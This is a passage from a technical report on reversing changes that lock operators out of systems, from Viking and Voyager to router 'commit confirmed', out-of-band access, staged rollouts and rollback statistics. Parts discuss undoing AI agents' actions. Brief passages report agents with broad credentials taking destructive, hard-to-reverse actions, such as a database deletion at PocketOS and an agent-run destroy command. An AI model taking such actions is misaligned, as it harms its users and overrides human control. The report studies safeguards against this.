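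Other systems use the idea of a transaction, a group of steps that a database can cancel as a whole. SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *POLAR* (2026), which compares its approach with both, works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so a reviewer can inspect those steps beforehand.

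These methods work only if the undo commands can still reach the system. If one of five steps changes a password or a firewall rule, an undo agent may be unable to log in to reverse any of the five. The version of POLAR tested in the paper checks the proposed recovery steps against the current state but does not fully simulate the state after the action, so it could miss a lockout.

### Sorting actions before they happen

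An agent could also treat actions differently depending on how well they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts them into four types: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can make good, and irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built and tested a similar scale with five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
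|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Can be made good at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing access rights or credentials | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

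Before the agent uses a tool, a program looks it up in a registry of 536 tools and checks the details of the request. Unknown tools normally go into R4. By default, the program asks a person about anything in R2 or above.

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the old state, whoever is acting can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Facebook's engineers had the old settings in 2021 but could not restore them, so their change would not have qualified.

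Of the 203 tools in the registry that can change something, 115 are in R4. These ratings are a draft made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 ratings, also with AI assistance, and agreed with 75 but rated 67 of the others higher, so the draft may be too lenient.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file, each on four versions of the file. All three worked if nobody had changed the file since the edit. When someone else had later changed a different paragraph, restoring the whole saved file erased that person's work in all four tests. The second method, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since, left the file alone. The third, a merge, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's, but left the decision to a human when both had changed the same line. The program withheld the edit if it could not save a copy first. The test software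 did the restoring and merging, which the released program can't do.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the program would have asked for approval. In 29 of them, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The program would have asked before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that distinguishes only between reading and writing would have asked before 18. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

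This protection requires many interruptions. The program would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. A person would have had to respond in 651 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, or about 85%. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them carefully. Grigorev was watching his agent when it announced the destroy command, and he let it run.

### Messages, payments and leaked data

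A backup can't undo a disclosure. An agent can delete a message it has posted, but people may already have read it, and leaked data may already be on someone else's computer. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't let a backup lower the class of an action that discloses information.

A copy of a file can't reverse a payment either. A refund can return the money, but it is a new transaction and may not make up for the trouble the payment caused. After Crane restored his three-month-old backup, the payment company Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in his database. He expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

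Delaying an external action that may be irreversible is safer than trying to reverse it later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which holding external actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. A delay suits an email that can wait a few minutes better than an urgent payment.

Waghmare and Sufi did not test recovery from changed permissions or withdrawn access. Their scale puts these changes in R3, so a person has to approve each one. But a person can still approve a bad firewall rule, and then neither the person nor the agent may be able to log in to undo it.

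## Ways to reverse a change when nobody can reach the system

A technician can drive to a server that a bad firewall rule has cut off, but nobody can visit a spacecraft, so its designers have to plan for a command from Earth that blocks all later commands. Such commands cut off Viking Lander 1 on Mars in 1982 and the distant probe Voyager 2 in 2023. NASA never regained contact with the lander, but it restored contact with Voyager 2 within two weeks.

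### Viking 1: a fallback that used the same antenna

Viking Lander 1 touched down in July 1976 and was still sending pictures and weather data about once a week in 1982. By then its batteries were wearing out, and experts recommended a new way of charging them. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, NASA sent the new charging instructions to the lander on November 19, 1982, but never received the signal it expected afterward. A shorter NASA history dates the loss to November 11.

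Engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a safety switch. A week later they found that the new instructions had overwritten the data the lander used to point its dish antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had failed earlier, and the other was permanently connected to the dish. The lander therefore needed the pointing data both to receive and to transmit, so any commands to repair it had to arrive through a dish that no longer pointed at Earth.

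The lander had a fallback program, which engineers had added in January 1982 so they could keep receiving data if the last receiver failed. After eight missed contacts in a row, or 56 to 64 days, the program would transmit without a command. But it used the same dish and pointing data, so its signal would probably have missed Earth.

Mudgway wrote that Viking Lander 1 should have transmitted automatically by February 11, 1983, but the engineers found no transmission. *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a news release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, gave May 5 as the first possible date for one. Both dates can be right if the lander received some of the later commands, because each command it received restarted its count toward an automatic transmission.

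The recovery attempt also suffered from slow, unfamiliar procedures. NASA had retired the computers that once sent commands to the lander automatically, so station staff typed them in by hand, at two minutes per command and no more than 24 at a time. A full set took

24 × 2 = 48 minutes

to load, and the engineers eventually wanted to send at least 30 commands every 20 minutes. They needed new software for this, which was ready on February 1, more than ten weeks after the loss. In early December, staff had also left out a required string of 256 bits, which invalidated three days' transmissions.

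The engineers calculated that their signal should have been 10 to 25 times stronger than the lander needed, even with the dish pointing the wrong way, but the lander did not respond. Nobody established why the repair failed. The dish may not have been pointing where their simulation predicted, or low voltage may have switched off the computer. The overwritten data almost certainly caused the loss of contact.

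### Voyager 2: a reset already on the calendar

On July 21, 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The spacecraft was 12.3 billion miles away, so the center of its beam missed Earth by about

12.3 billion × tan 2° ≈ 430 million miles

or more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Voyager 2 could not receive ordinary commands, and its data no longer reached Earth.

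By August 1, NASA had combined several antennas and detected a faint signal, which showed that Voyager 2 was still working. The station in Canberra, Australia, then sent a high-power command, which JPL called a "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn to face Earth again. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long. NASA began receiving data again on August 4.

If the shout had failed, the engineers would have waited for Voyager 2 to reset its orientation, which it does several times a year. The next reset was due on October 15, 86 days after the faulty July commands. It did not require a command from Earth, and those commands had apparently left the program for it intact. Viking's fallback, however, depended on data that the faulty command had destroyed.

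The scheduled reset matters more than the quick recovery in 2023 suggests. Only one dish, at the Canberra station, can send commands to the Voyagers, and NASA scheduled it to be offline for upgrades from May 2025 through February 2026, except for brief periods in August and December. A similar mistake during most of those months could have left engineers with only the reset to restore contact.

### Treating silence as a fault

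When a spacecraft receives no commands, its operators may be content or locked out. They can remove the ambiguity by sending a message regularly, or after every change, as long as all is well. Locked-out operators can't send the message, so the system should treat its absence as a fault and try to restore itself. If operators merely forget to send it, the system will undo a good change or start an unnecessary recovery, which usually does little harm.

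Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer in case commands from Earth stop getting through. In the example in NASA's *Onboard Systems*, each command resets the timer to one week. If the timer reaches zero, the spacecraft is programmed to act as if it can no longer receive commands and starts to switch to other equipment on board.

Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes how Cassini, which orbited Saturn, would respond:

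1. It would enter a safe mode, switching off nonessential equipment and pointing its main antenna at the Sun, and then wait 15 hours for a command. From Saturn, Earth always appears close to the Sun.
2. It would replace pieces of radio equipment with their spares, one group at a time, and wait five to seven hours after each change.
3. It would switch to its spare main computer and start again from the beginning.

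Any command from Earth would stop the process and leave Cassini in the arrangement that had worked. Other automatic responses shut themselves off after running to the end, so that a false alarm couldn't keep them going forever, but this one repeated until it succeeded.

Morgan notes that designers usually don't have to protect a spacecraft against operators' mistakes, but her list of possible causes of lost contact includes a command that accidentally switches off a radio. The spacecraft responds to lost contact by trying its other equipment in turn, so it can recover from that mistake as it would from a broken receiver, without identifying the cause.

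The recovery program also has to survive the faulty command. NASA explains that spacecraft usually keep a minimal set of emergency instructions in read-only memory, where a runaway program can't erase them. On Magellan, which orbited Venus, these instructions took up one kilobyte. The commands that overwrote Viking's pointing data could not have damaged a copy stored this way.

A timer has to run longer than any normal gap in contact. Viking's operators had to reset the count when they missed a contact because another mission needed the ground antenna. A one-week timer on Voyager would have gone off repeatedly while the Canberra dish was closed.

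### Commit confirmed: the router that lets its engineer back in

Many routers can reverse a change automatically unless an engineer confirms it. On a Juniper router, an engineer normally puts new settings into effect by entering the command "commit". If she enters "commit confirmed" instead, the router returns to its previous settings unless she confirms the new ones within ten minutes, as Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* explains.

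Suppose that an engineer working from home wants to block unwanted traffic, but mistypes an address and blocks her own connection too.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | She enters "commit confirmed". The router checks the grammar of the new settings, stores the old ones and switches over. |
| 14:00 | Her screen freezes, because the router now rejects her connection. |
| 14:02 | She tries to log in again and fails, so she can't confirm. |
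| 14:10 | The time runs out, and the router puts the old settings back. |
| 14:11 | She logs in, finds the typing mistake and corrects it. |

The router's syntax check missed the mistake because a wrong address can still be valid. Reversing the change did not require anyone to notice the lockout, diagnose it or send a command. The engineer waited ten minutes, rather than the three hours that a trip to the data center took in the earlier example.

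Mike (2022) wrote on the NANOG mailing list that typing mistakes had forced him to send someone to a site hours away, and that "commit confirmed" had put an end to such mistakes.

Other manufacturers offer the same feature with different time limits, such as the five-minute default in IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback*. Both this limit and the previous one are longer than the two minutes it took Rogers' core network to start failing.

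An engineer has to choose "commit confirmed" each time, and she may skip it for a change that seems too small to need it but can still lock her out. Management software can apply it automatically. According to Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*, Junos Space uses the feature by default for every change on every device that supports it.

### Two copies of the software

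A timer on the router doesn't help if the new software crashes before the timer starts. Phones, routers and other devices therefore often keep two complete copies of their software in separate areas of storage. The device runs from copy A while it writes an update to copy B, so a faulty or interrupted update leaves copy A untouched.

A small program called the boot loader decides which copy to start. After an update it might work like this:

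1. It marks B as the copy to use and allows it three attempts.
2. It subtracts one attempt before each start.
3. If B starts properly and passes its checks, B marks itself as good, and the device keeps using it.
4. If the attempts run out before B has done so, the boot loader returns to A.

The boot loader subtracts the attempt before starting B because it may not be able to afterward. If B freezes instead of crashing, a separate hardware timer, called a watchdog, has to restart the device. If each failed start takes two minutes, the device would be back on its old software after about six minutes, without a network connection or a person at the keyboard.

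CrowdStrike's driver could not fall back to a stored copy in July 2024. Returning to a stored copy is faster than waiting for Microsoft's Quick Machine Recovery to download a repair, and it works offline. But the second copy takes up storage, and the boot loader needs protection because it usually has no backup.

### How automatic reversal fails

An engineer can confirm a change too early. If she confirms after ten seconds, she has tested little more than her own login, which may still work even if the change has cut off a thousand other people. She can also confirm by accident. Juniper's software treats "commit check" as a confirmation, although that command otherwise only checks the settings for errors. When several people edit a router's shared settings, any of them can activate everyone's changes, so a colleague's commit could probably confirm hers too.

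The same mistake can happen faster in software. Juniper's management software sends its second request immediately after its first. This probably shows that the software can still reach the device, which is the most important thing to check when a lockout is possible, but it leaves almost no time for other faults to appear.

Some faults appear after the time has run out. Suppose that a router's memory is 60% full and that new settings make it fill by another 2% of its capacity each minute. It will run out after

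(100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 20 minutes

At the ten-minute deadline, the memory is 80% full and the router still works, so the engineer confirms the change. A 30-minute limit would catch the fault, but it would also keep her out for 30 minutes after a typing mistake. No practical limit would have caught the months-old Windows defect that caused the Microsoft 365 outage.

According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a program can keep extending the deadline for confirming a change, which allows longer observation. If the program loses contact, the router restores its old settings. But if the program keeps extending the deadline for a harmful change because its own connection still works, the router never restores them. A single deadline can be at most 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years.

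The check may also measure the wrong thing. If a device marks an update as good once the screen lights up, it will keep an update that has broken its network connection, and then it can't receive the next one. A better check would contact the update server before marking the update as good. But a healthy device would return to its old software if that server was down, so the check should allow several attempts or use more than one server.

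Sometimes the old copy no longer works with the rest of the system, as in Amazon's example of the old program that can't read compressed data. Settings also have to match those on other machines. Suppose engineers change the password on both ends of an encrypted link between two routers. If only one router receives the confirmation, the other goes back to the old password and the link stays down, even though both routers followed their instructions correctly.

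Automatic protection can also interrupt contact. In October 2024, Voyager 1 switched off its main radio transmitter, apparently because of its fault protection system, NASA reported. The much weaker backup transmitter kept the spacecraft in touch, but engineers could not download scientific data or information about the spacecraft's condition. NASA said they reactivated the main transmitter and resumed collecting data in the week of November 18. Losing a few weeks of data is a reasonable tradeoff for a system that may save the spacecraft, and the backup transmitter helped limit the loss.

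### Separate lines to the equipment

Automatic reversal covers only the changes and faults that its designers prepared for. For everything else, engineers need access that does not depend on the system they are repairing.

The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares two designs for a management network. In a physically separate design, every important device has a dedicated connection to a second network with its own cables, equipment and servers. In a virtual design, management traffic shares lines with other traffic, and software separates the two kinds of traffic. The virtual design is cheaper and can still keep intruders out, especially with strong encryption. But if the shared line or router fails, both networks go down.

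*Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, published in December 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in four countries, recommends the physically separate design. The agencies wrote it to stop intruders after hackers linked to China had broken into several large telephone companies, but an outage like the one at Rogers is an equally good reason for a separate network.

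CISA also advises companies to allow management only from the separate network. This prevents an intruder on the ordinary network from controlling the routers, but it locks engineers out if the separate network fails. They need another way in, such as a direct console connection, to keep the separate network from becoming a new single point of failure.

A set-up can also satisfy security rules without being independent. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-02 Implementation Guidance* accepts management connections that are reachable only from inside an organization's own network. This keeps them off the public internet, but the organization can't use them if that network fails.

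Servers often have a built-in controller that runs separately from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down. With a suitable controller, a technician could have carried out CrowdStrike's safe-mode repair on an office server remotely. These controllers are attractive to intruders, and CISA (2023) warned that organizations often neglect their passwords and updates. A controller also needs its own network connection, because the router in front of a crashed server may be broken too.

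### Separate logins, instructions and telephones

A second cable is not enough if both networks use the same login server. NSA describes shared login and logging services as an often overlooked flaw in virtual designs, because an intruder can use them to cross from one network to the other. They also make the two networks fail together. Suppose that the main network is down for one hour in 1,000 and the emergency network for one hour in 100 (both figures are invented). If their failures are independent, both are down for

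1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of the time. If both need a login server that is down for one hour in 5,000, engineers are locked out of both at least that often, which is 20 times as much. The second network then provides much less protection than its price suggests.

CISA recommends a dedicated login server for network equipment, separate from the company's main user directory, and local accounts on the devices for emergencies only. This resembles Petach's scheme for routers. CISA also recommends changing an emergency password after each use and verifying that the use was authorized. Somebody must then update the printed or offline copy too, or the password on it won't work in the next emergency.

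Name lookup needs the same separation. Engineers can use a separate name server, as Maimon suggests, or a printed list of addresses, as Petach does, which needs no server but becomes outdated whenever an address changes. The offline copies should include whatever engineers would otherwise look up in the failed system, such as disk recovery keys, the steps for restarting services in order, suppliers' phone numbers, and account numbers like the one GitLab's staff struggled to remember.

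Phones on another carrier's network would have made it much easier for Rogers to assemble its staff. Two carriers can still share a tower or a fiber-optic cable, so a company with critical sites should ask both which routes they use. Walcer and colleagues, drawing on Google's outages, recommend setting up backup communication channels that don't depend on the main ones and testing them in advance. Staff also need to agree beforehand which channel to switch to, since they can't announce it over a broken chat system.

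A company that can't build as many backup logins as Cloudflare did might start with a backup login, backup phones and backup addresses for the few people who would make the first repairs.

### Drills

Apart from a real emergency, only a drill directly tests whether a recovery path works as its diagrams and written procedures describe. Walcer and colleagues advise companies to test their recovery mechanisms fully before an emergency. On the Viking mission, the staff who left out the 256-bit string were working under pressure with longer command sequences than they had used before. A rehearsal with a simulated lander would probably have revealed both the omission and the limit of 24 commands.

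A recovery drill is more useful when engineers switch off a test site's main connection than when they only imagine losing it. They then try to get in without it, find the right instructions, restore a known setting and restart the service, timing each step. Someone who did not write the instructions should carry them out, because the author may fill a gap from memory without noticing.

The drill can lock people out. Engineers can limit this risk by setting a timer that restores the connection after, say, 30 minutes unless they extend the time. They should first test the timer on one device, with someone standing beside it.

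Recovery paths also change between drills. If new circular dependencies appear at random times and each drill finds all of them, they stay hidden for half the interval between drills on average, which is six months with yearly drills and about two weeks with monthly ones. Testing every new software version, as Meta does, can shorten this time further.

Even frequent drills leave out part of a real emergency. Companies usually announce drills in advance and hold them when experienced staff are available, whereas the outages at Rogers and Optus began before dawn. A drill at one company can't reproduce a day when thousands of other companies are calling the same supplier for help. A company can rarely switch off everything that customers use, so it tests part of the system and assumes the rest will stay available.

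The people who plan a drill decide which failures are likely enough to rehearse. Facebook and Optus had both left the loss of their whole network out of their drills. Planners can partly correct for this by starting with a loss, such as "nobody can log in", without first asking for a plausible cause.

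## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far rollback can serve as a brake

Each fault in the table disabled a channel that people needed either to repair the fault or to tell customers about it. A fault can cut a channel directly or take down something the channel also depends on. Times run from the start of the fault.

| Case | Channel lost | How the fault cut it | Change withdrawn or cause known | Service back | What restored access |
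|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking Lander 1, 1982 | Commands from Earth | Directly | about 1 week | never | Nothing |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Status page | Shared dependency | not published | 4 h 17 min | No reported loss of access to servers |
| Google, June 2019 | Network capacity for repair tools | Shared dependency | 1 h 16 min | 4 h 25 min | Secure facilities, lower priority for other traffic |
| Facebook, 2021 | Network, out-of-band access, repair tools | Both; out-of-band failure unexplained | not published | 5½ to 7 h | Staff inside the data centers |
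| Rogers, 2022 | Management network, staff phones | Shared dependency | about 14 h | 26 h 17 min | Technicians on site, rivals' SIM cards |
| Optus, 2023 | Commands to about 90 routers | Directly | 6 h 16 min | 11 h 55 min | Resets, some of them on site |
| Voyager 2, 2023 | Commands from Earth | Directly | not published | 14 days | A high-power command |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Computers' ability to download the fix | Directly | 78 min | nearly 11 days (99%) | Restarts, repair by hand, scripts in the cloud |
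| Google, June 2025 | Status page | Shared dependency | 10 min | up to 2 h 40 min in the slowest region | Engineers kept their access |
| Amazon DynamoDB, 2025 | Some internal tools | Shared dependency | 50 min | 2 h 52 min (database only) | Temporary fixes to the tools |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Logins to internal tools and the dashboard | Shared dependency | 2 h 9 min | 5 h 38 min | Sending logins around the failed software |
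| PocketOS, 2026 | The customer's backups | Directly | under 10 min | about 3 days | A copy held by the provider |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Servers able to stay up | Directly | not published | 23 h 50 min | A new update |

Where the fault cut the channel directly, recovery took at least about 12 hours. Where the channel failed through a shared dependency, service returned within six hours in every case except Rogers. This difference makes sense because a shared dependency often leaves the machines running and some access open, so engineers can find another way in. The sample is small, though, and sorting the cases into these two groups takes some judgment. Optus's engineers, for example, also depended on the core network from which their routers had disconnected.

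Five companies published enough detail to separate the time spent finding the cause from the time spent on the work that followed. Finding the cause took about 29% of the outage at Google in 2019 and at DynamoDB, 38% at Cloudflare, and slightly over half at Rogers and Optus. The remaining work took between 2 and 12 hours. Better access would have shortened both parts, but a company that knows the cause and can reach its machines may still face a long restart, as Google did in June 2025.

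### Why far-reaching changes tend to block their own reversal

Most of the long outages began in networks, name lookup or software that a machine needs to start and stay up. Login systems failed along with them. Many programs depend on these components, so a fault in one does widespread damage. Repair tools are programs too, so they probably depend on the same components.

A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that engineers need ten tools for a repair, and that each tool is as likely as any other program in the company to depend on a given component. If a share d of all programs depend on it, the chance that its failure breaks at least one of the ten tools is

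1 − (1 − d)¹⁰

This is about 10% for a component that 1% of programs use, such as one that resizes photos, and 99.9% for one that half of all programs use, such as the login system. Engineers can lower the second figure only by building repair tools that don't use the common components.

Such changes also tend to get less scrutiny than new code. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, a review of recent outages, the programming blogger paddo (2026) observes that the fastest ways to change a system usually bypass the code release process, and that more people can use them with less review. Nearly all the incidents that the code-hosting service GitHub reported for February 2026 began with configuration, including a permissions change and a bad network setting. The underlying defects in such outages are often in code that has passed its tests for months.

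### The case for fast reversal

Nobody can approve or refuse a change in the seconds it takes to spread. Advocates of fast reversal conclude that a company should expect some faulty changes to get through and practice undoing them. They add that requiring approval can make changes more dangerous, because work piles up while waiting for approval and then goes out in one large release.

When each release is small, engineers can see what it changed and have little to reverse. *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* recommends releases of dozens of lines of code rather than hundreds. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, releases code about 180 times per working day, and a finished change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, according to Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026).

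When releases are frequent, others can follow a faulty one before anyone notices the fault, a drawback that this argument tends to leave out. At 20 releases an hour, one goes out every three minutes, so if a fault takes ten minutes to notice, three more have probably followed. Engineers then have to work out which release did the harm, as they did at Rogers, although small changes give them much less to search through.

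The workplace chat company Slack has published some of the best evidence for fast reversal. In mid-2023 it found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes the program that followed, which aimed to detect and repair a faulty release within 10 minutes automatically or within 20 minutes by hand. Customers had told Slack that they considered interruptions of up to about 10 minutes a blip.

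At first, Slack alerted engineers to problems automatically but left them to roll back changes manually. It introduced automatic rollbacks in April 2024, and by January 2025 the hours of customer impact from its changes had fallen 90% from their peak. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since the comparison starts from the worst quarter and Slack was running many other safety projects. But the company saw the sharpest improvement after automatic rollbacks began, as one would expect if human reaction time had been the main delay.

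### What a few blocked rollbacks do to the average

These results depend on the rollback going through. Suppose that a normal rollback takes 10 minutes and that one whose recovery path is broken takes 6 hours, about as long as Facebook's outage. If a share p of rollbacks is blocked in this way, the mean time in minutes is

10(1 − p) + 360p = 10 + 350p

| Share blocked (p) | Mean time to reverse a change |
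|---|---|
| 0% | 10 min |
| 1% | 13.5 min |
| 2.9% | 20 min |
| 5% | 27.5 min |
| 10% | 45 min |

The mean doubles when about one rollback in 35 is blocked. At that point, halving the number of blocked rollbacks saves as much time as making every normal rollback twice as fast. If a blocked rollback takes 24 hours, as Microsoft's recovery did in 2026, the mean doubles when only 0.7% of rollbacks are blocked.

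A company can easily overlook this because its typical rollback still takes ten minutes. Even with one in ten blocked, the median doesn't move. An engineer who has done 30 quick rollbacks in a row has good reason to trust the procedure, but 30 successes are quite likely even if p is 2.9%:

0.971³⁰ ≈ 41%

### How often rollback works

The outages in the table can't be used to estimate p, because they became known for going wrong, while a rollback that works in ten minutes rarely makes the news.

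In its annual letter for 2022, the payments company Stripe (2023) reported that it had released new versions of its core payments software 5,978 times that year. Its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of these ordinary releases (18%) because they failed the company's checks. That is about 85 times as many rollbacks as the table has rows.

If none of those 1,100 rollbacks was blocked, p was probably very small. With a true rate of 0.27%, the chance of 1,100 successes in a row would be

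0.9973¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a much higher rate is unlikely. At 0.27%, blocked rollbacks would add only about a minute to the mean. But Stripe counted releases that its systems had rolled back, so a release they could not roll back might be missing from the total. The company also did not report how long the rollbacks took, and paddo points out that it never said how many were false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' figure of 15.2% for Microsoft's AI services is a share of all severe incidents. It looks far less encouraging, but it doesn't show how often an attempted rollback fails.

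Stripe's releases were also probably the easy kind. New payments software runs on servers that a separate release system controls, and a fault in the software normally leaves that system alone. Changes to the network or the login system are much riskier to reverse, and an average over all changes can hide them. Suppose that a company does 1,000 rollbacks a year, that 980 concern ordinary software with p at 0.1%, and that 20 concern networks and logins with p at 20% (all invented figures). The expected number of blocked rollbacks is

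980 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.2 ≈ 5

Rollback is blocked for only 0.5% of changes overall, but four of the five blocked rollbacks come from 2% of the changes. The mean recovery time for that 2% is 80 minutes.

A company can measure its own p by recording every attempted rollback, including those in drills, with its duration and the type of change. It should keep separate records for networks, logins and start-up software.

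### The case for staged rollout

Releasing a change in stages limits the harm before anyone notices a fault. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes. A first stage of 1% would have exposed

8.5 million × 0.01 = 85,000

computers, provided that CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before moving on. At the earlier assumption of 15 minutes per repair, the manual work would have fallen from 2.1 million hours to about 21,000.

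Staging also protects a company against a blocked rollback. Harm is roughly the share of users affected multiplied by the time the fault lasts. A fault that reaches everyone and takes 10 minutes to reverse does as much harm as 10 minutes of full outage. With a first stage of 1% and a blocked rollback of 6 hours, the figure is

0.01 × 360 = 3.6 minutes

A blocked rollback after a first stage below about 2.8% does less harm than a successful rollback after a full release. This is the best argument for prioritizing staging over fast reversal, because a company can rarely be certain that its recovery path works.

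Stripe's figures support the same conclusion. Its payments software was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about 315 seconds of full outage a year. Even if the 1,100 rejected releases had caused all of it, each would account for less than 0.3 seconds on average. No rollback is that fast, so most of the rejected releases must have reached few payments, done little harm or been false alarms. Stripe did not describe its stages in the letter, but its job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* mentions "blue-green" traffic analysis. In a blue-green release, a company runs the old and new versions side by side and moves traffic between them.

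The first stage of a rollout has to include enough machines to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share f of machines, a company needs about 3/f of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a fault that crashes one computer in 1,000, that means about 3,000 computers. CrowdStrike's fault crashed so many that a few dozen would probably have been enough, far fewer than a 1% stage would have included.

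Each stage also has to last long enough for faults to appear. paddo reports that Amazon starts with one machine, then moves to a small region and on to larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach them all. Some faults take even longer to show up. The AI company Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its programming agent to three changes, one of which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Releasing such a change to 5% of users for six hours would probably have revealed nothing.

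A fault can also go undetected if the conditions that trigger it don't occur during the rollout, as happened with Google's quota check in 2025 and Microsoft's July update in 2026. Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic for Microsoft's cloud customers, had a staged rollout and a last known good state when it failed on October 29, 2025. A customer's valid settings passed through two versions of its control system and triggered a dormant bug. The outage lasted eight and a half hours. According to paddo, Microsoft had not tested the two versions together.

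Some changes can't be tried on 1% of systems first. A small company such as PocketOS may have a single live database, and a command to delete it affects every customer at once. Staging is therefore the better safeguard for changes that go to many similar machines, such as laptops or routers, but it can't protect something that exists only once.

### The case for careful approval

Approval has a poor record of catching bugs. Automatic checks passed the faulty changes at Facebook and CrowdStrike, and human reviewers would not necessarily have done better. But it is much easier for a reviewer to check whether engineers could still reach the affected systems if the change went wrong, and this doesn't require finding the bug. At Rogers, a network diagram would have shown that the management network ran over the core, even if reviewers had seen no problem with deleting the filter.

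This kind of review costs little if a company reserves it for changes to the recovery path. Suppose ten engineers each spend an hour on one such change, at $150 an hour (an invented figure). The review costs $1,500. Facebook's outage cost an estimated $60 million, so the reviews would pay for themselves if one in 40,000 prevented an outage like it. The same review for each of Stripe's 5,978 releases would have taken almost 60,000 hours of engineers' time a year and delayed every release.

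The company has to select these changes by what they modify. Rogers' software instead relied on how well the earlier stages had gone. A fixed rule requiring a laboratory test and senior approval for any change to the core's routing would have covered the harmful change.

Reviewers can still miss dependencies that nobody knows about, such as the odd ones that Meta's recovery tests exposed. Their judgment about whether engineers could still get in after a faulty change is much more reliable if someone has recently tested that access.

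Each of the three positions is strongest for a different kind of change, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fast reversal works well for ordinary software, which is most of what companies release. Staging should come first wherever a change goes to many machines, since it also limits the damage from a blocked rollback. Changes that could cut off engineers' access justify a slow review even if the company can stage them, and especially if it can't.

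### More changes, started by agents

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, announced at a conference on June 17, 2026, that coding agents now started more than half of the deployments on its systems, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier. In a recap of the conference, Vercel (2026) reported that deployments started by agents had grown 28-fold in 12 months.

Vercel's chief executive put the total at about six million deployments a day, but this includes previews, which are trial versions that developers check before release. paddo therefore reasonably reads the figures as evidence of who starts changes, not of how much live traffic they affect. Vercel also sells tools for agents, so its customers probably use agents more than most companies do.

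Even so, people can't approve changes one by one at this rate. Half of six million is three million a day, and at one minute each they would take

3,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 8 = 6,250

people working eight-hour days. Nobody needs to approve every preview, but review is already getting thinner. paddo cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes that nobody had reviewed rose by 31.3%. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents traceable to it. Neither study followed individual changes from review to failure, so they don't prove that agents caused the extra incidents.

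More changes mean more blocked rollbacks even if agents are as careful as people. Take a company with 1,100 rollbacks a year, of which 0.1% are blocked (an invented rate). It has about one blocked rollback a year. If its changes and rollbacks grow 28-fold, it has

1,100 × 28 × 0.001 ≈ 31

or one every 12 days. To return to one a year, it would have to make blocked rollbacks 28 times rarer.

The rate could also rise. A new version of a website is usually easy to reverse because the host still has the old one. But agents with broad credentials can make changes that are much harder to reverse, as happened at PocketOS. Vercel now offers short-lived credentials limited to particular tasks, which would make it harder for an agent to use a powerful token it happens to find. Vercel's monitoring agent can only read data by default. It can match an incident to the deployment that caused it and suggest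 a fix for a person to approve, which should help most when many small releases have gone out close together.

### Patching in a hurry

Security updates, or patches, increased sharply in 2026 because AI tools made software flaws easier to find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times (2026). That month, outages hit banks, airlines and Microsoft's own services, and experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. The causes were still unclear, however, according to the story, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that nothing indicated the outages were related.

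Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches are risky because companies often install them in core systems within hours, without the full set of tests, and because they change kernels and network components "that everything else depends on". These components are also the most likely to block their own rollback. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar point about testing in a television interview. Silverman (2026), in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, quotes him as saying that the risk is greater with older equipment and that people should prepare for months of it.

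The explanation is plausible, but it fits that month's best-documented outage poorly. The defect behind that Microsoft 365 failure dated from July, so a rushed November patch did not introduce it.

Rolling back a security patch also carries a risk that most rollbacks don't, because it restores the flaw the patch fixed. By then attackers may know about the flaw, since they can compare the software before and after the patch to see what changed. A company with a faulty patch may have to choose between an outage and being vulnerable to attack.

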